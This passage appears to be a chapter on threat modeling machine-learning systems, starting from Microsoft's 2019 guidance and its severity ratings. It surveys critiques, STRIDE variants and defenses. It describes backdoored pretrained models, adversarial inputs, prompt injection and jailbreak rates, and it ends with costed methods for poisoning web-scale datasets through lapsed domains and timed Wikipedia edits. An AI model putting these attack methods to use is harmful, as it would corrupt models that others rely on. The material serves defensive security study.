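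To prevent this, the guidance recommends training all sensitive models in-house. The futures company's three employees could do that with a small forecasting model, but not with a large language model. In-house training also protects only against a dishonest trainer, and a company that starts from a downloaded model could still get one that was tampered with in the model zoo. The guidance also suggests cataloging the training data or getting it from a trusted supplier with strong security, and threat modeling the company's dealings with the training service. Under its detection heading, the entry gives no method of detecting a backdoor and says only that the damage is already done once someone discovers the threat.

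In the last threat, the attacker exploits ordinary software bugs and leaves the learning algorithm alone. One example is a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits and overwrites whatever is next to it. If a library that reads images for a classifier has such a bug, a malicious image might use it to take over the computer. The attacker could then change every record in memory, including those that other people contributed. Marshall and colleagues judged that ordinary software was still easier to attack than the learning itself, so their countermeasure is to follow the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which security engineers can do here without a data scientist's help.

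### Defenses against altered inputs, and two admitted gaps

Adversarial perturbation has the longest list of countermeasures, many of them from research papers. The best known is adversarial training, which adds known attack inputs, correctly labeled, to the training data. Another is feature squeezing, in which the system simplifies an input, for example by reducing the number of colors in an image, and compares the model's outputs for the original and simplified versions. A large difference suggests an attack.

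Monotonic classification suits spam filters. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 2 or more, "pills" adds 3 points and each harmless word subtracts 1. A spammer can get through by adding two harmless words, which lower the score to 1. In a monotonic filter, harmless words subtract nothing, so the score stays at 3 however many the spammer adds. The drawback is that harmless words can't lower the score of a pharmacist's genuine email about pills either.

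Marshall and colleagues also suggest a minimum time between queries. An attacker who needs 10,000 queries would take about 28 hours at one every ten seconds. But they acknowledge that some attackers can probe offline, which leaves no traffic to slow down or notice.

In March 2020, four months after Microsoft's list, CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, took a more pessimistic view. It called adversarial training the only well-tested defense for a model that must face hostile input, and warned that even this training guarantees nothing. It also said that defenses that pre-process the data, which would include feature squeezing, do not work against an attacker who knows about them. Microsoft's 2019 list does not rank defenses by how well they work.

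Marshall and colleagues introduce this half of the guidance as steps already in use to protect Microsoft's products, but in two places they admit that the company had barely started on the defense they recommend.

The first is differential privacy, a defense against membership inference. An attacker might want to know, for example, whether a particular patient's record was in a hospital's training data. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the result very much. Formally, a training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

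P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If the attacker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the patient is in the data, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This is 52.5 percent when ε is 0.1 and 73 percent when ε is 1. Stronger privacy requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

Marshall and colleagues call the field "nascent" at Microsoft and recommend research into which methods work in practice. For now, they suggest dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training, and model stacking, which combines several models. They expect these methods to help only to some extent.

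The other gap is in homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so an outside trainer never sees the records. It is the only countermeasure listed for a malicious provider who recovers training data, but Marshall and colleagues report "little current investment" in it at Microsoft. A product team with this problem in 2019 would have done better to follow the advice about training in-house in the entry on backdoored models.

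### Whether a misclassification is an elevation of privilege

Marshall and colleagues contradict themselves about perturbation attacks. They write that the result "isn't necessarily" an access violation or an elevation of privilege, but they compare attacks in which the attacker chooses the model's answer to remote elevation of privilege, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model.

The description is right more often than the parallel. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, which covers ordinary software, defines elevation of privilege as running arbitrary code or obtaining more privilege than authorized, and Microsoft still uses that definition for Windows. A spammer who rewords a message until it passes the filter has done neither. They were always allowed to send email, they still can't read the recipient's messages, and the model's weights are unchanged. The spammer has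 bypassed a protective feature. The bug bar puts this in a separate category, which includes bypassing a firewall as an example and has a default rating of Important.

The parallel holds when a model decides who gets access. CERT/CC describes eyeglass frames that make a facial recognition system identify the wearer as a person chosen by the attacker. The attacker gains that person's rights if the match opens their account, but gains nothing if the app only sorts vacation photos. The correct parallel therefore depends on what the product does with the output, which teams work out when they list the actions that could harm customers.

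The ordinary bug bar rates even a true elevation of privilege on a server as Critical only when the attacker is remote and anonymous, and as Important when the attacker has logged in. Marshall and colleagues rate all misclassifications chosen by the attacker as Critical, but they also stress that many people who attack models are customers with valid keys. For those attackers, the rating is one step too high.

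The comparisons with denial of service are even weaker. Marshall and colleagues rate random misclassification and reduced confidence as Important because both resemble a temporary denial of service. But Microsoft's ordinary bug bar rates a temporary denial of service as Moderate if the attacker is anonymous and Low if not, unless a small attack has a disproportionately large effect.

The guidance compares indiscriminate poisoning, including the futures breach, to an authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset. The ordinary bug bar's example is a user who crashes the server that handles a company's logins. Tampering is a better match, because the price service never crashed. Microsoft lists changing a database through SQL injection as an example of tampering, and also rates it Important. The severity is the same either way, but an engineer who has an outage in mind will check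 whether the service is running rather than check the records for tampering.

Others also struggled to score these flaws. Outside Microsoft, the usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it was unclear how to score machine learning flaws for risk and impact. CERT/CC treated misclassification as a flaw in the training algorithm and wrote that its impact "varies widely" with the model's purpose. It left the scoring fields blank, which produced a score of 0.

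*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes a trial score for such a flaw. The score was based on high damage to integrity and the assumption that the effects could spread from the model to the car or robot around it. The paper calls the result "probably not a reasonable CVSS score" and suggests that the problem lies with CVSS. In another case, outsiders could copy the model in Proofpoint's email filter and use the copy to write malicious emails that scored well. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's score as 3.7, or Low, in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020). Under the 2019 guidance, the flaw would have been rated Important because an email filter is a security-sensitive model.

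### How Microsoft's ratings changed

The 2019 guidance refers readers to a companion bug bar for help in sorting reports of these flaws. That page, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), describes nine of the attacks. It omits ordinary library bugs, which is reasonable because the ordinary bug bar covers them. It also omits models that an outside trainer has taught to misclassify chosen inputs, although the guidance rates them Critical. The page gives no severities and instead refers readers to a newer classification from the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles reports of flaws. The guidance's own ratings stayed in place after that classification came out, so an engineer can find two different severities for the same flaw.

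Microsoft announced the new classification in August 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which set out three categories: manipulating a model's response to a single request, manipulating the model during training, and inferring confidential information by using the model. Existing rules still applied to other vulnerabilities. For example, editing a model's stored weights is ordinary tampering, and making a model respond slowly is ordinary denial of service.

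The announcement also raised the standard of proof. A wrong output counted as input perturbation only if the finder showed that a clear change to a valid input consistently produced wrong outputs and had a security impact. Likewise, getting text into a prompt counted as a flaw only if it substantially changed the model's behavior. Microsoft called this "command injection", partly because the command could also be hidden in an image. The classification table now uses the more common term, prompt injection.

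Severity now depends on the harm and on how sensitive the data is. The table compares four flaws that appear in both systems.

| Flaw | 2019 guidance | Later classification |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input gives a wrong output | Critical or Important, depending on the type | Critical if it exposes another user's data or uses their privileges without a click; Important if they must click; otherwise a content issue |
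| Copied model | Important or Moderate | Critical for confidential weights, Important for general, Low for public |
| Reconstructed training data | Important; Critical if sensitive or personal | Important for confidential data, Moderate for general, Low for public |
| Membership inference | Privacy matter, no severity | Moderate for confidential data, Low for the rest |

"Confidential" here covers two of Microsoft's data classes, Highly Confidential and Confidential. Exposing or losing Highly Confidential data would do significant harm to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers, while exposing or losing Confidential data would do moderate harm. General data is business data not meant for the public.

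Microsoft has reversed the relative severity of copying a model and recovering data from it. In 2019, recovering personal data from a model could be rated Critical, while copying the model was rated Important at most. Stealing a copy of a confidential model is now Critical, and reconstructing a customer's confidential record from it is only Important. This protects the model's owner better than the people in its training data. The 2019 ratings were inconsistent, though, because recovering personal data through queries was Critical but recovery of the same data by a dishonest provider was Important.

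The change for membership inference is an improvement because a security team that receives a report of it now has a severity rating to work with. Marshall and colleagues had called it a privacy issue and left the response to privacy staff, although they included it because security and privacy overlap. It is still reasonable to classify it under privacy, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, does.

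The later table's treatment of altered inputs is harder to defend. In 2023, Microsoft rated manipulated responses as more severe if other users saw them or if they fed into decisions affecting those users. That would cover a malware detector that lets a virus through, or a car that misses a stop sign. The later table is about stealing a user's data or acting with a user's privileges, which suits an assistant that can read email. Missing a stop sign exposes nobody's data, and it is a stretch to call the resulting crash a privileged action on someone's behalf. That leaves "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles. An engineer rating threats to a car or a malware detector would do better to use the 2023 wording.

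The second of the 2023 categories, Model Manipulation, included poisoning only if it had a demonstrable effect on the finished model, such as a backdoor that survived training and that specific inputs could trigger. Microsoft's table rated poisoning Critical if the model made decisions affecting other users or generated content for them, and Low if it affected only the attacker. By that rule the futures breach would be Critical, because the partner's customers also see the forecasts, whereas the 2019 guidance rates it Important. The 2023 approach seems better, since the loss depends on who acts on the forecasts and not on whether the attacker had a precise target. Microsoft reserves the right to change its classifications at any time, so it is worth checking the live table before relying on the rating for poisoning.

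Severity also determines how much Microsoft pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. After Microsoft raised the awards for flaws in its Copilot assistant in November 2024, a high-quality report of a Critical flaw earned up to $30,000, an Important one up to $12,000 and a Moderate one nothing. Membership inference, which is Moderate at most, therefore earned nothing. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025) introduced awards of up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws. It also added the severity table for ordinary online services alongside the AI one, to hold Copilot reports to the same standards as reports about Microsoft's other services.

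### Which flaws other companies accept

Most AI vendors have published nothing comparable. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which are the rules for outsiders reporting a flaw. They found that 36 percent had no reporting channel and only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws at all. Four of the most supportive vendors, including Microsoft, had a severity system specifically for AI.

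The policies that mentioned AI generally accepted reports of the threats on the 2019 list. Piao and colleagues counted nine that accepted reports of model copying and one that excluded them. For data poisoning the count was six to one, and for adversarial examples four to one. Prompt injection was more disputed, with ten policies accepting reports and four excluding them. Eight policies excluded jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, and three accepted them. Six excluded hallucinations, or made-up answers, and one accepted them. These numbers are small, and a vendor whose policy doesn't mention a flaw may still fix it. The software company Cursor, for example, has patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI.

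Vendors were most willing to accept flaws described by their result, such as access to another customer's data, which nine policies accepted and none excluded. Piao and colleagues think this supports the view that a leak deserves a fix whether it came through a database command or a prompt. The finding also supports Microsoft's move from rating the type of attack to rating the harm. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors readily accept reports of model copying because their own intellectual property is at risk, which may also help explain why Microsoft now gives it such a high severity rating.

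Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but according to Piao and colleagues, no vendor stated that such flaws were in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Microsoft had therefore told its own engineers to plan for model stealing four years before it clearly invited outsiders to report it.

Some vendors exclude flaws because they can't repair them. OpenAI told researchers that problems with a model's behavior are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. A high rating on a bug bar does little for a flaw that nobody can fix. For neural net reprogramming, Marshall and colleagues want teams to set an acceptable time to fix a reported problem and make sure that it no longer occurs after the deadline. That works for their example, weak access controls on a facial recognition service, but less well for misclassification, since CERT/CC warned that an attacker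 who can interact with a model of this kind can always fool it. The team may then have to leave the model as it is and limit what the product does with a wrong answer.

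## Specialists' critiques and threat models built by others

Adam Shostack, who wrote a 2014 textbook on threat modeling, reviewed the 2019 guidance in his first blog post of 2020. He was glad that Microsoft was still investing in threat modeling, and sympathetic because conversations with people at OpenAI had shown him how hard it is to work out what can go wrong with a model. Most of his criticisms of the guidance were about how a team would use its questions, and threat models that others have since published support several of these criticisms.

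### Shostack's objections

Shostack thinks some of the review questions amount to "did you diagram?" A team that has put its training data on a data flow diagram has already answered "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?", because the diagram has an arrow from the users to the data. The same goes for about seven of the 33 entries, including those on pretrained models and on who can query the service. For these entries, drawing probably works better than asking, because people forget data sources in conversation but notice a box with no arrow leading into it. The other entries need more than a drawing, since a diagram doesn't show how a team would notice poisoned data or whether it could go back to an earlier model.

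The "change" in trust boundaries puzzles him for the same reason, since someone who already tracks every boundary has nothing to change. In Microsoft's defense, a security engineer who has never seen a training pipeline may not know that those boundaries exist, so even a reminder is useful, though a sample diagram beside the questions would have been more useful.

Shostack showed why with an example from the *Failure Modes* taxonomy, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray and the software's finding changes from normal to abnormal. According to the taxonomy, this attacker needs no special privileges. In Shostack's sketch of such a system, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the hospital keeps its scans in a store of clinical images. Anyone could add noise to a copy of the scan that ended up on Instagram, but the altered copy wouldn't change a diagnosis unless someone put it back in the hospital's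 store, which requires write permission. The attacker therefore needs privileges and also commits tampering in the ordinary sense.

If the same model runs on a website where people upload their own scans for a second opinion, anyone can submit an altered scan, and the taxonomy's description is correct. The model and the noise are identical in both cases, so only a diagram of the system can show who is able to attack. Who can attack also affects the severity rating, because Microsoft's ordinary bug bar treats anonymous attackers as more serious than logged-in ones.

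Shostack conceded that he would not expect analysts using STRIDE to find perturbation attacks without special training. That is a good argument for the list of attacks in the second half of the guidance.

He also worried that the questions, written in the present tense as if the product already existed, would lead readers to conclude that a security adviser does threat modeling at the end of a project, just before launch. He rewrote several of them in the future tense ("Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?") and added one about what the team will do to bring in each new data source. That question could lead the futures company to budget for a second price feed if it is asked early, but a week before launch the team would probably have little time to act on it.

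Marshall and colleagues intended the questions for security design reviews, and the SDL puts threat modeling in the design phase, so they didn't mean the questions to be used late in development. But a team can't measure error rates across several models until it has those models, so a reader could easily take the list for a pre-launch check. By 2026, Microsoft was telling teams to start threat modeling early and repeat it.

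Shostack's last complaint was that the guidance hardly covers bias. Three of the eight questions on harm to customers concern trolling or bad press, and the only question that mentions bias is about "overtly biased" data from trolls. He had in mind facial recognition that works less well for some races, and software that scores résumés differently when the name is racially stereotyped. The taxonomy does include distributional shift, in which a model receives data unlike its training data. Shostack thought this was a poor way to prompt people to consider bias, because a model can also learn bias from representative data. For example, a hiring model trained on an accurate record of unfair decisions will make similarly unfair ones.

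He allowed that Microsoft might deal with bias elsewhere, and the company's AETHER committee had a separate working group on fairness. That division makes sense inside Microsoft but doesn't help a small company that downloads only this document. Recognizing bias had also been one of the five challenges in Microsoft's 2018 paper.

Shostack later published *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. It separates threats to a machine learning tool, such as prompt injection or theft of the model, from threats the tool creates, such as a phishing email it writes for a criminal. Three of the diagrams compare sources of training data. The one for Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, shows no check on data quality between Twitter and the bot. Shostack admits that the diagram is wrong about how Tay learned, since Microsoft did not retrain a full model after every message.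 Even so, the missing check makes the risk of trolling clear enough that a reviewer hardly needs a question about it.

### Seventy-eight risks in nine components

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies machine learning security, published its own analysis two months after Microsoft's. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) began *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* with a diagram of a generic system with nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. They assigned 78 risks to these components, listed controls after each group of risks and selected a top ten.

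A team uses the analysis by matching its system to the nine components. McGraw and colleagues did this for Google's translation model. The raw data included Wikipedia articles and news sites. Dataset assembly meant pairing sentences in two languages and splitting words into pieces. The public reached the inference algorithm through Google Translate.

Many of the 78 risks involve no attacker, because McGraw and colleagues hold that an unreliable system cannot be secure. For example, a public data source may change how it represents its data. If the futures website replaced closing prices with daily averages, every number would still be a plausible price, and the model would quietly get worse. None of Microsoft's 33 entries covers this directly, although asking the question about wrong outputs that cause no error might eventually expose it. The Berryville list also covers racist assumptions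 in raw data, which Shostack had found missing from Microsoft's list.

The list's drawback is its length. McGraw and colleagues call it "dauntingly large" and say they wrote it mostly to organize their own thinking. If a team spent the first hour of a two-hour meeting agreeing on how the system works, it would have 46 seconds for each of the 78 risks. It would have almost two minutes for each of Microsoft's 33 entries, which is still little time to discuss how to recover from a poisoned dataset.

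Shostack had doubts about this list too. In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he could not tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". The list mixed things an attacker might do, things that might go wrong, and consequences such as legal trouble. It listed tampering with input data as "trustworthiness". He also wondered when anyone should use the list, and whether the plan was a series of meetings of senior engineers. He concluded that it was "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", though somebody could build a tool from it.

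McGraw and colleagues hoped their work would reach machine learning engineers, security practitioners and people who specialize in both fields. Shostack suspected that this last group would benefit most from it, and noted that someone could test this. Microsoft's questions, which are for people with only one of the two skills, could be tested the same way.

### Defining what security means for each asset

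Mauri and Damiani (2021) wrote *STRIDE-AI* from the perspective of security practitioners who have to deal with machine learning. They criticized Microsoft for building on a list of known attacks without defining the security properties a system should have. Their method starts with six properties, each the opposite of one STRIDE threat: authenticity, integrity, non-repudiation, confidentiality, availability and authorization. They define each specifically for machine learning. For example, a model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise, so a spam filter that responds instantly but guesses does not count as available.

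Their definition of confidentiality is stricter. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its records, then swaps one patient's record for a random one and trains again. If the first model is confidential, someone who watches it run should learn no more about that patient than they would from watching the second. This resembles differential privacy but has no number for how much leakage is acceptable.

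The analyst then lists the system's assets, chooses the properties each one needs and reads off the threats. Mauri and Damiani tried this on software that a European renewable energy company used to predict equipment failures and manage power flows. Sensors at a power station send readings to a data logger, which signs them. The company's platform processes the readings, labels the training data and sends it to an outside platform that trains the model. The diagram of this system has nine assets.

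For the stream of training data they chose integrity and authenticity, which led them to consider tampering and spoofing. They split tampering into two attacks. Injecting false readings fails because the readings lack the logger's signature, but changing the labels succeeds because the company adds them after the logger has signed. Microsoft's questions about who can change the data might have revealed the same problem, but only if someone taking part knew where the labels came from. They found it by drawing the steps in order, which again illustrates Shostack's point about diagrams.

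Mauri and Damiani's general table matching assets to properties gives raw data four properties but not integrity, so an analyst who followed it for the futures company would skip tampering with scraped prices. In the energy case, they assigned integrity to raw data anyway. Their definition of integrity has the same gap as Microsoft's definition of tampering, since it covers only changes by unauthorized parties.

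Mauri and Damiani ranked the threats with DREAD, an old Microsoft scheme that scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering averaged 4.4 out of 10 and spoofing 4.0, both rated medium. They acknowledge that such scores are subjective and inconsistent, so the 0.4 difference means little.

### Husky AI and the missing supplier

In 2022, Tidjon and Khomh wrote in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* that the field lacked concrete applications of threat assessment. That was slightly unfair, since a few people had already published worked examples.

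In 2020, the security researcher Johann Rehberger built a small web service that classifies pictures as huskies or not. He diagrammed it in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, including the training pictures, the stored model, the public interface and the notebook that held his code. Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* reports that the tool automatically listed 96 potential threats. Rehberger found them thorough but repetitive, and says engineers often complain that the tool produces too much noise.

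He chose nine threats to try on his own system. Six involve files and software libraries, such as stealing the model file, replacing it, or altering the pictures on disk. An ordinary STRIDE session could have produced all six. The other three involve finding or making pictures that the model gets wrong, and they require some knowledge of machine learning.

Using STRIDE, Rehberger also found that someone could replace the model file and deny it, and that he had nothing in place to prove otherwise. He notes that people often forget this kind of threat, repudiation. None of Microsoft's 33 entries includes a question about who last changed the model, although several include questions about changes to the data.

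Rehberger got his training pictures from Bing's image search. He considered an attacker who alters them in transit or on disk, but his published threats don't include one who posts misleading pictures online and waits for Bing to return them. Microsoft's questions would probably have caught this attack, because Marshall and colleagues tell readers to assume that the data provider is already compromised. Rehberger was experienced, and his post links to Microsoft's taxonomy, so the omission is decent evidence that the questions about suppliers add something to STRIDE.

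### From a web server to the training data

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the technology company NEC, studied larger systems. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, they used Uber's and Google's machine learning platforms as references and listed 15 assets, eight threats and 21 attack techniques. The three goals they give attackers (tampering, denial of service and information disclosure) are among STRIDE's six categories, though they did not work through STRIDE.

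They then extended MulVAL, a program that works out how an attacker could get from one flaw to the next, and demonstrated it on a simplified company network that they designed to be vulnerable. The network has a public web server, a prediction service, and an internal store of training data from which a server retrains the model every hour. The program found two ways an attacker could make the model give a wrong answer.

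- The attacker queries the prediction service like any other customer and adjusts the input until the model gets it wrong.
- The attacker breaks into the web server through a flaw in its software, uses it to reach the internal store, alters the training data by SQL injection and waits for the next training run.

Existing tools can trace the second route only as far as the altered data, because they treat a dataset like any other file and don't represent its link to the model that learns from it. A reviewer using ordinary STRIDE could stop at the same point, correctly recording "tampering with the database" but missing that the tampering also changes the model's later predictions.

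Bitton and colleagues calculated the risk of each route by multiplying its impact by the likelihood of every step:

Altered input: 0.61 × 0.33 = 0.20

Poisoned data: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

In the second line, the chance of breaking into the web server is 0.71, the chance of the SQL injection is 0.61, and the chance of the poisoning itself is 0.35. The impact is 0.66, twice that of an altered input, because poisoning can make the model useless as well as wrong. Even so, the program recommends dealing with altered inputs first.

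A survey of eight experts produced a similar ranking. The experts compared attributes in pairs, for instance by judging which kind of access is harder for an attacker to get, and Bitton and colleagues turned the answers into severity scores. Poisoning, which Marshall and colleagues had called the greatest threat in the field, scored relatively low because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

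Both can be right, because they considered different systems. Bitton and colleagues put the training data behind two firewalls, whereas Marshall and colleagues were concerned with public data that nobody curates. If anyone can contribute to the data, as with the spam filter, the attacker doesn't need to break in, and the first two factors drop out of the calculation. The risk of poisoning is then 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23, which is higher than the risk of altered inputs. These numbers are rough, and the impact score doesn't account for whether the model drives a car or sorts photos. But they show that a team should diagram where its own data comes from before adopting anyone's ranking.

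The experts also judged attacks far harder against companies that test a new model on a small part of their live traffic before switching to it. Marshall and colleagues don't ask about this precaution.

### A pedestrian detector

The most detailed recent case applies ordinary STRIDE to software that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) diagrammed a published research system as 16 elements: two outside sources, four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. They rated the likelihood of all six STRIDE threats for each element, and only six of the 96 ratings were high. Five of those six concern the source of the images or the flow that brings them in.

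STRIDE's six categories covered nearly everything on Microsoft's list. Zhang and colleagues classified poisoned images and backdoored pretrained models as spoofing of outside sources, and model stealing and membership inference as information disclosure. They did this without Microsoft's questions, but their process includes a data scientist whose job is to point out weaknesses specific to machine learning. The case therefore shows what STRIDE can do when a participant already knows the attacks.

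They then tested defenses using street scenes from 27 German cities. The table gives the miss rate, roughly the share of reasonably large and visible pedestrians that the detector overlooks.

| Condition | No defense | With defenses |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| 10% chance of poisoning each training label | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Small changes to every image at inference | 35.6% | 14.9% |
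| Two kinds of altered image combined | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defenses clearly helped, but they caused a few more missed pedestrians when nobody was attacking and raised the time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. Adversarial training with early stopping (ending training when results stop improving) sometimes did as well as or better than the whole set of defenses.

These results are little evidence of whether the threat modeling helped, because poisoning and altered images are the best-known attacks in the field and a team could have chosen to test them without drawing a diagram. The backdoored pretrained model is a more interesting product of the analysis because it came from considering what an outside supplier could do, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

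Small companies may struggle to copy the process because it has eight specialized roles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that small teams would have to combine them. The futures company has three employees, so each would have two or three roles.

All of these people tested their own methods, usually on one system they had chosen or built themselves. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, shows how little such a test can prove. Karagjaur collected 24 attack variants from 45 sources, tied them to seven system assets and checked the result against one language model, Mistral Small 3.1. The result scored 0.93 out of 1 for completeness because the real system fully matched all but one of the assets. That score measures how well the diagram fits the model, not how many threats a security engineer at another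 company would find with it or how long they would need.

Karagjaur also ran a jailbreak test, in which 78 percent of the applicable prompts produced harmful output, and 70 percent still did with the official safety measure on. The threat is real, but jailbreaking was already well known before this threat model included it.

### Extending STRIDE or replacing it

In 2020, Shostack left open whether it was better to treat the new attacks as subtypes of STRIDE, an approach he was trying in his own courses, or to write a new list, as Microsoft had. People were still arguing in 2026, when *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, a post by Novack on Shostack's blog, described one camp that sees nothing new in AI security and another that wants entirely new frameworks. Novack places himself in between. He is also announcing a course that teaches this middle position, but his reasoning is sound. Lists of threats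 go out of date, so security engineers need to understand how data pipelines and models work.

Altered inputs are the hardest case for those who would keep STRIDE as it is, because specialists can't agree where to put them.

| Source | STRIDE category for an altered input |
|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | Elevation of privilege or denial of service |
| Shostack + Friends Blog | Tampering, in the X-ray example |
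| Embrace the Red | Spoofing in the discussion, tampering in the list of threats |
| Mauri and Damiani | Spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service or elevation of privilege |
| Bitton and colleagues | Tampering |
| Zhang and colleagues | Spoofing and tampering |

The disagreement matters because the category suggests a remedy. An engineer who files the attack under spoofing will check the caller's identity, and one who files it under tampering will check whether the file still matches its signature. Neither check stops a legitimate customer from uploading a picture they have already altered. A plain description of the attack is more useful here than any of the six labels, which is the best argument for a separate list like Microsoft's.

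STRIDE is still worth using, since applying it to Husky AI revealed the missing log, and the newer methods mostly keep it. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a framework unrelated to Mauri and Damiani's of the same name, retains the six categories but redefines them for generative AI, so that tampering includes contaminated training data and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking. Analysts mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the data flow diagram, list the threats at each one, draw attack trees and choose defenses by risk score. They then test the system with existing attack software. Redefining elevation of privilege as jailbreaking creates a problem, because a chatbot that writes something forbidden has not necessarily gained any rights, and a team still needs a name for the case in which it has.

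*ASTRIDE* (2025) instead adds a seventh category, for attacks specific to AI agents, and uses AI models to find threats directly from a system diagram. If a stranger's email makes the clinic's assistant change a booking, elevation of privilege describes the attack well, because the stranger has used rights that belong to the assistant. The seventh category is mainly a reminder that text in an email can work as a command, which the names of the original six don't suggest. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that analysis of language models must go beyond traditional STRIDE and follow the whole path from the user's input through the prompt template to the response.

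Comparisons of these methods have so far mostly covered features, and they have not always been reliable. *CORTEX* (2025) faults Mauri and Damiani's method for lacking severity scores, although their energy case includes some. *ASTRIDE* cites both Mauri and Damiani and a separate STRIDE-AI by Zhou and colleagues, so at least three methods share that name. In January 2020, Shostack had asked people to name and version their threat models so that others could discuss them precisely.

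A table of features doesn't show whether a team would find more threats with six categories, seven, or Microsoft's 33 entries. To find out, someone would have to give the methods to comparable teams that had no part in writing them, have each team examine the same system, and count the threats each team found and missed.

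## Experiments on poisoned data and backdoored models

Marshall and colleagues ranked data poisoning as the greatest threat in machine learning and told teams to track where their data came from and watch it for changes. Hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. Few had examined how anyone would do that to a large public dataset, what it would cost, or how many records it would take. Experiments since 2023 have answered much of this, and they support the guidance's concern about poisoning more than the defenses it recommends.

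### Links and snapshots that change after curation

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to change a dataset after its curators have finished it.

The first attack affects datasets of captioned images. Many of these datasets contain only captions and web links to the images, because storing the images costs too much or copyright and privacy rules restrict sharing them. Users download the images from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then some of the sites' domain names have lapsed because their owners stopped paying for them, and anyone can buy those names and put different images at the old addresses.

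LAION-400M lists 408 million images. By buying lapsed domains for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of them, or about 40,800 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05 percent, or 204,000 images. Another list, COYO-700M, was vulnerable the day it came out. Collecting its links had taken nearly a year, and some domains had already lapsed, so $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1 percent of its images.

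Carlini and colleagues then tested whether so few images could affect a model. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged. All the images came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. In a second test, a safety filter flagged a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90 percent of the time.

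They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The 2019 guidance includes a question about how a team secures the connection between its model and an online data store. Securing the connection would not have helped here, because Carlini and colleagues obtained ordinary security certificates for the domains they bought. A downloader using an encrypted connection would have confirmed that it had reached the right address, even though the address had a new owner. A question about whether the data has changed since the curator looked at it would have been more useful, but none of the 33 entries includes it directly.

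The other route uses scheduled snapshots. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but people who train models work from copies of the whole site that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying runs through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. If an attacker edits the article just before it is copied, the bad text stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later.

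"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles. The researchers made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. The median for the other languages studied was 8.2 percent.

### What hashes repair and what they cost

Carlini and colleagues proposed that curators who distribute datasets as lists of image links also publish a cryptographic hash of each image, so that a downloader can discard any file whose hash doesn't match. The curators of six of the datasets adopted this, and the team added the check to the most popular download tool.

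The drawback is that a hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes an image or saves it in a new format. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A team that enforced the hashes would have discarded about 62 percent of the images it could still download, probably almost all of them harmless. Some hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image to get past them.

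Hashes also do nothing if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets included hashes, but almost none of the download scripts people wrote for those datasets checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

A matching hash, like a signed manifest, only proves that the data hasn't changed since the curator recorded it. The futures company can avoid the lapsed-domain problem by training from its own dated copies. This is practical for a table of prices but much less practical for hundreds of terabytes of images.

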